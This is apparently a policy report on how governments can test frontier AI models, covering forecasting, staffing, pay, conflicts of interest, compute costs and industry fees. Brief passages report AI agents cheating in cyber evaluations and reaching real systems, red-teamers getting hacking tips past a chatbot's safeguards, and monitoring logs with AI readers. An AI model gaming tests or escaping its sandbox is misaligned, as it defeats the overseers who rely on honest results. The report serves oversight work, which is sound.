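AISI describes its fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, but its trends can be checked in the same way. With the small token budget, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025. Doubling every 8 months would give 29 minutes by April 2026, and doubling every 4.7 months would give 45. The best models that month reached about 2 hours. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time, so starting from it overstates the error, but even from a horizon of 32 minutes the faster trend would give only 90 minutes. AISI corrected its estimate within three months, which is a good reason to repeat the tests often, but the corrected estimate was still too low.

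Weather services know how accurate their forecasts are because they score every one. A government could begin to do the same for AI by publishing numerical forecasts with dates, such as a 70% chance that the best model will pass a certain time horizon, on a stated token budget, by next June. But results would come in slowly, and officials might hesitate to publish forecasts that could embarrass them.

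### Whether a state has to train large models

A government that trained a large AI model would learn what its own method can do. A single run of 10^26 FLOP would cost more than $200 million, and officials would learn little from it about the improvements that companies have found but not published, which now account for much of the progress in AI. A weather service needs a supercomputer to simulate the atmosphere, but a training run doesn't simulate the AI industry.

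The best argument for a government training large models is that it would learn the process from experience and could carry on if companies stopped cooperating, but it can get much of this benefit for less money. Staff can learn how scaling works, and where forecasts based on it go wrong, by training a series of small models for a few hundred thousand dollars. For experiments on a large model, they can download one that is 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, at least in hacking, and train it further with reinforcement learning.

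To forecast AI progress, a government would do better to spend the money on long tests of every important model, repeated at several token budgets. The information most likely to change a forecast is the results of AI companies' small training runs and the scores of their unreleased models. A government can't produce those figures on its own computer, however large, so it has to get them from the companies.

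## Hiring and keeping people who can use the machines

A government that can get into companies' models and pay for the tokens still needs people to design the tests and interpret the results. Staff are also most of the cost of testing. In the $84 million annual budget that IFP drew up for CAISI, compute is 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, and contracts and grants are another 10%:

$84 million ÷ 1.18 ≈ $71 million for staff and overheads

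$71 million × 0.08 ≈ $5.7 million for compute

The plan therefore spends about $12 on people for every dollar it spends on compute. Very long tests could change that ratio, since the tokens for a year of such tests could cost more than the whole compute budget.

### The jobs in a testing body

Test designers decide what to measure and how to score it. NIST's December 2025 job notice, *Apply on USAJobs*, sought someone to design evaluations for CAISI and check the evaluation methods, including automated scoring. An agency without such people has to use public tests, which may have been in the models' training data, or accept the developer's own tests.

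Engineers build the sandboxes, keep hundreds of agents running and make sure the logs are complete. Without experienced engineers, a test can cost five times what it should because the software loses the discount for cached input. Worse, agents can reach real systems, as happened at AISI.

Subject specialists judge whether an answer would work. A model can write a fluent laboratory procedure that leaves out the step where amateurs usually fail, and a programmer wouldn't notice. Specialists also need security clearance for classified tests.

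Red-teamers look for ways around a model's safeguards. AISI's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it passes such findings to the companies so they can fix them. An agency without this skill may report that a model refuses dangerous requests when a determined user could get it to comply within hours.

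IFP expects the engineering work to be heaviest at the start, because finished tests could "run for many years before needing major updates". That looks optimistic, because AISI's longest cyber tasks are already no longer hard enough for the newest models.

### Staff numbers and pay

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, The New York Times reports. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's, suggesting CAISI has about 30 people. The European AI Office is larger than either, but Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026, before the office's latest expansion, that only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety.

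| Body | Staff | Advertised pay for specialists | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | roughly 100 | up to £145,000 (about $195,000) | security clearance |
| CAISI | about 30 (estimate) | about $121,000 to $197,000 | US citizens only |
| European AI Office | 140, of whom 40 on safety | about €50,000 to €56,000 after tax (2024) | first contract one year |

The European figures come from artificialintelligenceact.eu, which puts net pay for a specialist without children at about €4,180 to €4,670, presumably per month. Family allowances add to this. An AISI specialist on £145,000 keeps roughly £89,000 after income tax and national insurance, before pension contributions. That is nearly twice what the experienced European specialist takes home, though the British post is probably more senior.

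AISI and CAISI pay almost the same at the top, so salary alone can't explain why AISI has grown so much larger. But the same salary buys less in the United States, where the companies competing for these people have their headquarters, and one of CAISI's advertised locations is San Francisco. CAISI also has less money for posts, and its citizenship rule excludes many AI researchers. AISI can hire foreigners, and an American leads its red team.

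All three pay far less than the frontier developers. The New York Times reports that many AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages. AISI's top specialist salary is about a tenth of a package worth $2 million a year, though this ratio is only a rough guide because such packages are usually mostly shares and may cover several years.

Europe's difficulty seems to be filling posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of 2025, for a total of at least 160. The later figure of 140 implies that it hired too slowly or lost people. The Office expects to fill about 40 more contract posts during 2027, according to a recruitment call by the European Commission (2026). The call covers technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, so far fewer than 40 of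 the new staff may be able to run a test.

### Turnover at the top of CAISI

Little public data exists on how long ordinary staff stay at these bodies, but CAISI's leaders have not stayed long. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

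In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials, a tenth of its staff of about 30, to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November officials at the centre were being asked to report informally to a White House office, and the centre still had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Supporters think the change could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that political officials will soften its findings, and scientists who share that fear have a reason to leave that higher pay won't remove.

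AISI's leadership hasn't been entirely stable either, since it had only an interim director in May. But he came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, so its staff can reasonably expect someone in government to read their work.

### Ways around the pay scales

AISI gets around civil service pay limits by splitting the salary in two. In an AISI notice reproduced in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, the most senior post pays as follows:

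£68,770 base salary + £76,230 technical talent allowance = £145,000

The allowance is more than half of the total. It lets AISI pay for scarce skills without raising the base salary for everyone at the same grade. But a specialist who moves to an ordinary policy job elsewhere in government would presumably lose the allowance, so leaving for industry may be easier than taking AI knowledge to another department.

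CAISI uses direct-hire authority, which applies to occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. This lets NIST appoint any qualified applicant without ranking them all or giving preference to military veterans. One such agent-security post can last up to four years, but it may start with a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless officials certify in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. Somebody leaving a secure job at a developer might hesitate over that condition, particularly after what happened to Burns.

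H.R. 9363, the bill that would establish CAISI in law, would go further on pay. The House Science Committee text would let the Commerce Secretary appoint up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the normal rules on hiring and pay. The ceiling would be the vice president's official salary, about $290,000, or nearly half as much again as CAISI's best advertised salary. Fifteen people at that rate would cost:

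15 × $290,000 = $4.35 million a year

This is more than a fifth of the $20 million a year that the bill would authorise. These experts would still earn far less than in industry, so the higher pay would mainly help people who already want to serve but can't accept the present salary. IFP notes that NIST already has some power to pay senior scientists above the usual cap, which makes the bill helpful but not essential. The bill would also expire five years after becoming law, so a researcher who joined in the fourth year could not count on a long career there.

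Higher pay doesn't speed up security checks. In September 2026, the cybersecurity agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). CAISI tried to avoid such a wait in May by advertising for a biologist who already held a top-secret clearance (NIST, *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*). Someone with that clearance can start work on classified tests immediately, but the requirement excludes nearly every biologist at a university or an AI company.

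### Conflicts of interest

People who know frontier models well have usually worked for the companies that make them, and often own shares in those companies. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the institute. Selling removes the conflict of interest, but few people can afford to give up the possible gains. The New York Times reported in May that Anthropic's value could soon reach $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023, although new share issues would have made an early investor's gain smaller than that 225-fold increase.

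CAISI's staff must file a confidential financial report within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Disclosing shares is less expensive for employees than being forced to sell them, but it protects the public only if someone reads the reports and keeps staff from testing companies whose shares they own. Staff who hope to work for a developer later can also be tempted to test it leniently. A waiting period before they can take such a job reduces that temptation but deters recruits who want to spend only a few years in government.

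Secondments let an agency borrow people while another employer keeps their jobs open. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows this for universities and some nonprofits but not for ordinary companies. H.R. 9363 would require CAISI to report each year on its staff shortages and whether temporary postings from outside government, including fellowships, could fill them. The bill would also permit exchanges with similar institutes abroad.

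Someone on loan from an AI developer would return knowing the government's test questions and perhaps details of a rival's unreleased model. The agency can bar such people from testing models made by their employer and its competitors, but CAISI's agreements cover five developers that all compete with one another, so little pre-release work would remain for them. They could still build general software or test open-weight models. A university researcher is easier to place, as long as the university doesn't depend on a developer's grants.

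Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, suggests preparing teams of outside experts whom the government could call in during a crisis. Given the backlog at CISA, these experts would need their clearances and conflict-of-interest checks well beforehand.

The Federation of American Scientists received 3,700 applications for one fellowship programme, according to its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Most applicants probably couldn't run a large agent test on their first day, but some could learn. IFP wants Congress to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could pay for fellows at NIST. Developers might then pay the people who test their models. The foundation could refuse money from companies whose models are being tested, or pool donations so that no donor chooses or pays a particular fellow.

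Agencies can bring in whole teams through contracts. In October 2026, the company Scale published DualChem through a partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). DualChem is a chemistry test intended to help agencies judge the risks of AI models. Scale also sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025, so Scale could profit from helping its customers do well on the test. CAISI can protect itself by keeping some questions private and checking whether models do as well on those as on the published ones.

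Another option is a federally funded research centre, a private organisation that does research for one government sponsor under a long contract. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department. Such a centre can pay more than the civil service and doesn't need to sell to AI companies, but it has reason to please its sponsor. Reviewers who don't depend on the same department would help counter that. The department would also need some experts of its own, because officials who can't run a test themselves will struggle to tell good contract work from bad.

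### How the weapons laboratories kept their knowledge

After 1992, new staff at the American weapons laboratories could not gain experience of a nuclear test, so hiring could not replace the experienced people who were leaving. The laboratories recorded interviews with veterans, and Los Alamos set up a classified course in which experienced designers taught newcomers and supervised their research. The simulation programme had set its 2004 deadline partly because of this loss of experience.

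In the 2000s the government needed more Fogbank, a material used in an old warhead, but no longer knew how to make it. Few records survived from the 1980s, and nearly all the people who had made it had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product was faulty. They eventually discovered that modern purification was removing an essential impurity from the ingredients. The original workers hadn't known about the impurity's role either, so even complete records would not have explained it.

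The laboratories had advantages in keeping staff. Contractors run them, so their scientists are not on civil service pay scales. The work had steady funding for decades, and a physicist who wanted to design nuclear weapons or use the world's fastest computers had almost nowhere else to work.

AI testers can do similar work at a developer, with more compute and for much more money. A public body can instead offer early access to several companies' models and a chance to influence policy. A mid-2026 job notice from the AI Security Institute, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, advertises "direct lines to No. 10". These attractions depend on companies continuing to share their models and ministers continuing to listen.

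Some AISI staff call their job a "tour of duty", so a testing body should plan for people to leave. Suppose that 30 specialists stay three years each on average, and that replacing one takes six months:

30 ÷ 3 = 10 departures a year

10 × 0.5 years = 5 posts empty at any time

A sixth of the specialist posts would always be vacant. The agency could halve the time each post stays empty by starting the search three months before a specialist leaves, and it would lose less knowledge if new hires ran a few tests alongside the people they were replacing.

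### AI agents as testing staff

AI agents could relieve some of the staff shortage. IFP describes an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models scored 97% on the measure of improvement, while two human researchers scored 23% in a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The comparison group was small, but the gap is large, and a testing body does this kind of research.

The project had a score for the models to improve. Much of an evaluator's work has no such score, because a test is good only if it predicts what happens in real use. For a rare disaster, nobody may ever find out whether the prediction was right. IFP considers the evidence less clear for "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, than for programming. It also notes that gains on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to messier ones.

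Reading logs is a more immediate use. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens to its record at each step reaches a 50-million-token limit after about 316 steps, with a record of some 316,000 tokens. That is roughly 240,000 words, or 16 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. For the 535 runs in one pass through AISI's cyber tasks:

535 × 16 hours ≈ 8,600 hours for people

535 × 316,000 tokens × $5 per million ≈ $850 for an AI model

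People would need almost five working years to read everything. Many runs end early, which shortens the job, but no agency of 30 or even 100 people can read it all. Agencies therefore almost have to use AI readers, especially since AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Staff still have to check the AI reader. If it misjudges five of the 535 logs and staff reread a random tenth, they have about a 59% chance of seeing none of the five (0.9^5). They would do better to plant known examples of cheating among the logs and count how many the reader catches. Writing realistic examples takes an experienced tester. AISI's search for flaws in its own platform similarly relied on its senior engineers.

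The best available model for reading test logs may come from the company whose model is under test, or from a competitor, which creates a conflict of interest. Vaintrob warns that growing reliance on AI could weaken the government's oversight of AI companies. Testers can have models from two developers read the same logs and then investigate any disagreements themselves, or they can run an open-weight model on a machine they control. The second option also protects classified material and keeps working if a company withdraws its service.

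For now, AI agents can probably do more of the work of engineers than of test designers or specialists with security clearances. They can build environments, write variations on existing tasks and sort through logs. A small agency could then run many more tests with the same staff, but it would need more compute, and its few senior people would have more results to judge.

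## Owning, renting or requiring access

A testing body can buy machines for its experiments, rent them, or use those of the company whose model it is testing. Whether buying or renting is cheaper depends mainly on how many hours a year the chips are busy. Control also matters, because whoever controls a machine can usually watch, slow down or stop the work on it.

### What an hour on a public machine costs

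For a machine that the government owns, the cost of one GPU hour is:

(purchase price ÷ years of life + yearly running cost) ÷ (chips × 8,760 × utilisation)

Isambard-AI cost £225 million and has 5,448 chips. If it lasts five years, and leaving out any running costs that the £225 million doesn't cover:

£225 million ÷ 5 years = £45 million a year

full use: £45 million ÷ (5,448 × 8,760) = £0.94 per GPU hour

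half use: £0.94 ÷ 0.5 = £1.89 per GPU hour

Estimates of rental prices vary a lot by source. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October customers of specialist cloud firms were paying $2.74 (£2.04) an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (£2.63). Isambard-AI uses a related chip, the GH200, and the lowest offer for one in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* was $2.29 (£1.71) an hour. Conversions are at $1.34 to the pound.

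Isambard-AI looks cheaper than all three at full use, but a fair comparison has to include electricity, repairs and operators, which a rental price already covers. If these add £15 million a year, the cost rises to £1.26 an hour at full use, £1.57 at 80% use and £2.51 at half use. Owning is then cheaper than the £2.04 rental only if the chips are busy more than about 62% of the time. The threshold rises to 74% against the cheapest GH200 offer, though that price is unlikely to be available for 5,000 linked chips.

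A well-run research machine can reach those levels. A machine that only tests new models probably can't, because its work comes in bursts. Suppose that an agency needs 500 chips for three weeks, four times a year:

renting: 500 chips × 504 hours × £2.04 × 4 = £2.1 million a year

owning: 500 chips × £41,300 each ÷ 5 years = £4.1 million a year

The owned chips would cost twice as much even before running costs, and would sit idle for more than three-quarters of the year unless the agency lent them to researchers between tests.

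### How ageing changes the answer

The five-year life is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, contrasts three views: pessimists expect three years of useful life, big cloud companies write off their chips over six, and the hardware itself survives for seven to nine. With the same £15 million of running costs and 80% utilisation, Isambard-AI's cost would be:

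| Years of useful life | Cost per GPU hour |
|---|---|
| 3 | £2.36 |
| 5 | £1.57 |
| 6 | £1.38 |
| 9 | £1.05 |

At three years, renting at £2.04 is cheaper. At five or more, owning is.

Chips seldom wear out that quickly. Zeoli cites a university computing centre that had to replace only 0.82% of its H100s a year, or about 45 chips for a machine the size of Isambard-AI. That record covers only 146 days, so it could miss faults that appear with age, but Oak Ridge ran more than 27,000 older Nvidia chips at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them ever had one type of serious memory error. Google's cloud kept one model of chip in service for nine years.

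The better reason to worry about ageing is that an hour on an old chip may be worth less each year. If the rental price of an H100 starts at £2.04 an hour and falls by a quarter every year, it averages £1.24 over five years. That is well below the £1.57 that an hour on one of Isambard-AI's chips costs, so a government that bought the machine would have done better to rent.

Older chips were still in demand in 2026. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the H100, a chip from 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month, because companies couldn't get enough newer chips. That was still about half the price of a B200, which is two years newer. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, the cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts into 2029 for chips from 2020. Ornn's *The Economics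 of Open-Weight Inference* argues that cheap open-weight models keep old chips useful, because people can run those models on them at low cost. Ornn runs a market in computing time, so it benefits if people believe old chips hold their value, but the CoreWeave contracts also suggest that they do.

By the end of the year, evidence about the GPU rental market was mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. A few days later, 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) cited three price indexes that showed a stable market, apart from one small drop. In one index, the B200 rented for $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months earlier. At that rate, a cloud company recovers the cost of a chip in about nine months. A government that rented the chip continuously for five years at the same rate would pay more than six times its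 cost, though rents probably won't stay that high.

A long contract makes an agency with a fixed budget less vulnerable to price swings in either direction. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that the price of renting a B200 at short notice rose 28% between May and November, while the price of a two-year contract rose only 14%. But under a long contract the agency also pays for idle hours, as it would if it owned the machine.

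Agencies that only need to query a model don't have to buy or rent chips. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that chip rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell. This favored testers who bought access to a hosted model over those who rented chips to run one.

### What a government gains by owning

The cost comparison leaves out most of the reasons for owning. A government can do secret work on rented machines only if the cloud provider accepts its security rules. The largest providers also have conflicts of interest. Google and Microsoft develop frontier models, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so an agency that tests a model on one of their clouds may be relying on the model's developer, the developer's investor or a rival. Specialist cloud firms have fewer such conflicts, though many depend on a few AI developers for most of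 their income.

Guaranteed capacity matters more when chips are scarce. A 22% rise in rents cuts the hours a fixed budget buys by 18%, and in a real shortage the agency might find nothing to rent when a dangerous model appears. The European weather centre keeps its own supercomputers for a similar reason, but it has a deadline twice a day. A testing agency has emergencies less often, so a small machine of its own, with the right to rent more, would cover most of them.

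Owning hardware can also help a government train staff, but civil servants learn little if the supplier's engineers run the machine. Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute report *Computing Commons*. They found a shortage of people who can link large numbers of chips and write efficient software for them, and noted that many governments rely on hardware companies to teach these skills.

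The institute supports public compute with conditions. Davies and Vipra want independent bodies to allocate it, users to publish their findings, and funding to last a decade while decisions on what to buy stay flexible. They cite ARCHER2, a scientific supercomputer in Edinburgh with no GPUs, as a warning against inflexible purchases. Some of their interviewees called it the "wrong bet" once AI research took off. They prefer the design of Isambard-AI, which has a modular data centre, so engineers can replace parts of the machine without rebuilding the rest. Buying in stages also reduces the risk of being stuck with old chips, but each stage has to be large enough for the biggest jobs.

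Nagar and Eaves argue on economic grounds that governments should pay for compute as an input to public goods. A public good is something that people can use without using it up and that nobody can be prevented from using. Scientific knowledge is the usual example. Its producers can't charge everyone who benefits, so they tend to be short of money, and now that research needs AI chips, they are short of those too.

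A published safety test fits this description well. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a company that makes tests of AI models but captures only a fraction of their value to society, a fraction they call α. The company keeps improving its test until another dollar of spending brings it only a dollar in return. Society would want it to continue until another dollar brought everyone together only a dollar. With a simple assumption the gap is easy to calculate. If a test's value grows with the square root of the money spent on it, the company spends α² times the ideal amount:

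α = 0.3, so α² = 0.09

A company that captured 30% of the value would spend 9% of what it should. The 9% figure comes from the square-root assumption, but any similar assumption gives a shortfall.

Esposito and Zhang make a strong case for public funding but a weak one for government-owned computers. In their account, expert judgment is the scarcest input, because few people can write test questions that still distinguish between the best models. A government could accept their whole argument, spend the money on those experts, and rent all the chips it needs.

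The most ambitious case comes from Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), who favour "public AI", meaning models and infrastructure that public institutions fund and are accountable for. In *Position*, they argue that releasing a model's weights is not enough, because most people lack the chips, data and engineers to use them. They argue that governments should therefore pay to run and maintain models as well as train them. They also point out that an outside auditor who uses a company's service often can't verify which version of the model is answering, or whether it behaves the same way for ordinary customers. They would make access for auditors a condition of public funding, keep fixed copies of each version, and ensure that the organisation being tested doesn't provide the computers.

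Those conditions would work for models that governments pay for, but they don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. A public supercomputer makes a tester independent only if the tester also has the model's weights. For a closed model, the company must either agree to hand them over or be legally required to.

### Who profits from public spending

Critics on the left object that public compute sends taxpayers' money to the companies that already dominate AI. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that campaigns against concentrated power in technology, made this case against NAIRR in 2021, when the federal task force was still designing it. With another group, Data & Society, it argued that a national resource built on commercial clouds would deepen researchers' dependence on a few companies in the name of democratising AI. The two groups also questioned whether the government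 should help more people do research on the companies' terms.

The pilot that followed confirms part of this. Davies and Vipra report that $30 million of its resources came from the federal government and $80 million from companies. The companies therefore gave more than they received. But a researcher who learns on one firm's cloud with free credits will probably stay as a paying customer.

Owning the machines doesn't remove the subsidy, since the government still has to buy chips, most likely from Nvidia. Davies and Vipra's interviewees added that a government that insists on hardware designed for AI has fewer suppliers and less bargaining power. Cambridge's recently bought Zenith and two of the American Energy Department's new machines use AMD chips instead. That spreads the money a little more widely, though AMD is also a large, established company.

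Vouchers have the same problem. India dropped a plan for a single cluster of 10,000 GPUs and decided instead to subsidise companies' use of commercial chips, through a programme worth about 45.7 billion rupees over five years. Users can choose their chips, and the government avoids committing to one design. But the rules for becoming a supplier favoured large, established firms, as Davies and Vipra report.

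The owner of a facility may still depend on a supplier's software, updates and pricing, according to *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty. Zeoli gives the example of Nvidia, which in August 2025 stopped supporting a generation of chips in the new version of CUDA, the software that most AI programs need to run on its hardware. The chips were about eight years old and still worked. Their owners could keep using older software, but more and more new programs would not run. A government can reduce this risk by paying for portable software, as the Energy Department has done for its scientific programs through several generations of hardware. Staff at the Edinburgh centre told Davies and Vipra that software tends to commit a facility to a supplier for longer than hardware does.

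Market-minded critics argue that companies already provide good AI cheaply, that open models are easy to rent, and that governments are slow, can't attract talent and are prone to capture by special interests. Tan and colleagues set out these objections and answer the first by pointing out that companies can withdraw what they offer. In April 2026, for example, Alibaba ended the free version of its coding assistant, Qwen Code. They answer the charge of inefficiency by citing successes such as GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope.

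The first reply is persuasive for testers, who can lose access to a model when they most need it, as parts of the NSA did in June. It is less persuasive for ordinary users, who can usually switch to another cheap service. The second reply shows only that public projects can succeed, which nobody doubts. A finance minister can't learn from a list of successes how often such projects fail.

Companies also misjudge how much computing power they will need. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to and no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). But a start-up with idle servers has a strong reason to rent them out quickly, because it is losing its investors' money, while a ministry may not even record that its chips are idle.

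### China's national computing network

China has gone furthest in treating compute as a public utility. In 2021 it began a National Integrated Computing Power Network, meant to connect the country's data centres so that users can buy computing time much as they buy electricity. According to Nagar and Eaves, one of its main parts is China Computing Net, a grid of AI centres and supercomputers led by Huawei and the state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. Another is the "East Data, West Computing" plan, which named eight national hubs and put data centres in western provinces such as Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where clean energy is cheaper, to serve users in the crowded east.

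Local governments in China did much of the building. Cities opened more than 30 "intelligent computing centres" full of AI chips, and some gave start-ups vouchers that cut the price of computing by 40% to 50%. Davies and Vipra see advantages in this arrangement because cities can experiment within a national framework. China also created exchanges where data centres can trade scarce equipment.

Officials got credit for building centres even if no one used them. In July 2025 Reuters reported that many of the new centres were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity. At 25% utilisation, the cost formula gives £3.77 an hour for a machine with Isambard-AI's price, before running costs, which is nearly twice the market rent for an H100. By July 2025 China's planners had begun a national review of data centre projects and tightened the conditions for new ones. The industry ministry was also working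 with the state telecoms companies on a platform to sell the spare capacity.

China was short of good AI chips at the same time. American export controls limited what it could buy, and Nagar and Eaves note that Chinese companies were hoarding the chips they could get. There could be both a shortage and a surplus because a large training run needs thousands of identical fast chips in one place, which a city with a few hundred slower chips from several manufacturers can't supply. Connecting centres through a network doesn't help much, since the chips in a training run constantly exchange data and long distances slow that exchange.

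A network of scattered centres is much better suited to jobs that split into independent pieces, such as testing. A set of 535 agent runs needs no communication between runs, so 50 small centres could share it. Spare public capacity could be useful to a tester even when nobody wants it for training, provided each centre is secure enough to hold the model and the test questions.

The Chinese programme was built for industry and science, so it provides good evidence on state-led building but little on whether ownership helps a government oversee AI. A target for the number of chips can be met with machines that sit idle, and Britain's target of 420 exaFLOPS by 2030 has the same weakness. A target for hours of useful computing would be harder to meet that way.

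### When the developer hosts the test

Testing a closed model on the developer's own machines costs taxpayers the least, but the testers lose some independence, and how much they lose depends on the details of the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the model's computing | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts the model and gives free tokens | developer | limit the number of runs, see the questions, withdraw access |
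| Developer hosts the model and the government buys tokens | government | see the questions, switch versions, withdraw access |
| Developer hosts the model under a European order | unsettled | dispute the order, delay |
| Government runs the weights on a rented machine | government | refuse to supply the next model |
| Government runs the weights on its own machine | government | refuse to supply the next model |

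The most obvious way for a company to weaken a test without appearing to is to give the tester too few free tokens. Tan and colleagues mention that companies sometimes give outside evaluators credits worth $1,000 or more, which the EU's code of practice for AI developers encourages. At AISI's average of $10 a run, $1,000 pays for 100 runs, less than a fifth of one pass through AISI's cyber tasks. The tester would have to use fewer tasks, fewer attempts or smaller token budgets, any of which makes a dangerous ability easier to miss.

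Paying for the tokens fixes this cheaply, but the developer can still see the questions unless it actually turns off logging. Testers can at least detect whether the developer has swapped the model by repeating a few private questions throughout the test and checking whether the pattern of answers changes.

Renting a machine protects the tester almost as well as owning one, unless the provider has a stake in the result. In all five cases, unless the law says otherwise, the developer keeps its most important power, which is to decide whether the government sees the next model at all.

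### Fees from the industry

A government can also make the industry pay without letting it decide how the money is spent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has worked this way for decades. By law it must recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. A company that wants approval for a reactor design pays roughly $300 an hour for the staff's time, and operators also pay a yearly fee of a little over $5 million for each operating reactor. The fees go to the Treasury, and Congress sets the commission's budget.

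The commission also has its own software for checking companies' safety calculations. When a company applies to build or change a reactor, it submits calculations showing that the fuel would stay cool in an accident. NRC staff review these and, in important cases, repeat them with the commission's programs. One, TRACE, simulates how water and steam carry heat away if, for example, a pipe breaks. Another, MELCOR, which Sandia develops, simulates what happens if the core melts. If the two sets of results disagree, the staff ask the company to explain. The commission shares the programs with regulators abroad, who use them to model their own reactors and report problems with the software.

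An AI regulator funded this way would cost the companies little. If the five developers with CAISI agreements split the $84 million a year that IFP recommends, each would pay about $17 million, less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in four hours.

The fees must be compulsory, or they become another kind of donation. A reactor can't legally operate without a licence, so its owner has to pay. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so a developer that disliked its bill could withdraw. The European Union could charge fees more easily, since companies that sell models there have to comply with the AI Act, but the law would need to provide for the fees.

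Fees also expose a regulator to pressure from the companies that pay them. When reactors close, the remaining owners have to cover more of the commission's fixed costs, and Congress responded to their complaints by capping the yearly fee. In 2024 it also voted to reduce the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors. Companies that pay by the hour have a reason to complain about thorough reviews. An AI regulator could avoid that by charging each developer a flat share, based for instance on its compute spending, regardless of what the tests cost or find. With only five or so companies paying, each would still have a lot of influence over the legislators who set the fee.

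The comparison with nuclear power is also limited because an AI regulator would need the model itself, even if it had excellent software and plenty of fee income. NRC staff can simulate a reactor from its drawings and the properties of steel and water, but nobody can work out how a closed AI model will behave from a description of it. The nearest equivalent to the NRC's independent calculation is to run the model's weights on a machine the regulator controls, using tests the developer hasn't seen.

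### Should a state train its own frontier model?

Some people want governments to go further and build AI models that compete with the best. Tan and colleagues mention proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, and an "Airbus for AI", named after the aircraft maker that several European countries created to compete with Boeing. Under the Airbus proposal, each country would have its own public body, run like a utility, and these bodies would work together.

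Public money has produced good models. LAION, a German nonprofit, used public supercomputers to train models that connect images or sounds with text. One of them, CLAP, was being downloaded 14 million times a month in January 2026, more than twice as often as a popular language model from Meta. Sweden paid for GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish. These projects had narrow aims and needed only a modest amount of compute.

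Public efforts to build general language models have done worse. Tan and colleagues, who support such efforts, concede that European countries divided their computing among so many national projects that none had enough for a frontier model. The largest current effort, OpenEuroLLM, involves 20 institutions and has more than 10 million GPU hours on four European supercomputers. Tan and colleagues call the quality of its models so far "unremarkable" next to the leading open-weight families. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million GPU hours on H100s. OpenEuroLLM has about a seventh of that time, and some of its chips are slower than H100s.

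Europe could find the rest. JUPITER alone could complete such a run in about four months if it did nothing else. But a state that skipped the experiments companies do before such a run would probably get a large, mediocre model. A state would also struggle to pay the researchers, though a separate public company might do better.

A state with its own frontier model would also be regulating that model's competitors. It might be lenient about its own model's faults, or use what it learned from testing competing models to improve its own. Separate agencies could handle development and regulation, but both would answer to the same ministers, who would have publicly promoted the model.

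The strongest reason to build a shared public model is to give a country's hospitals, ministries and testers a backup if foreign companies cut off access. For now, a government can get a backup much more cheaply by keeping copies of the best open-weight models. Running one copy on 16 rented chips for a year would cost about $384,000 at October's prices. This option lasts only as long as companies keep releasing their weights. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 will be the last of Meta's open family, and many of the best remaining models are Chinese, which some governments won't trust for sensitive work. If companies stopped releasing open models, a shared public model would be much easier to justify, but the countries that wanted one would need several years to learn how to train it.
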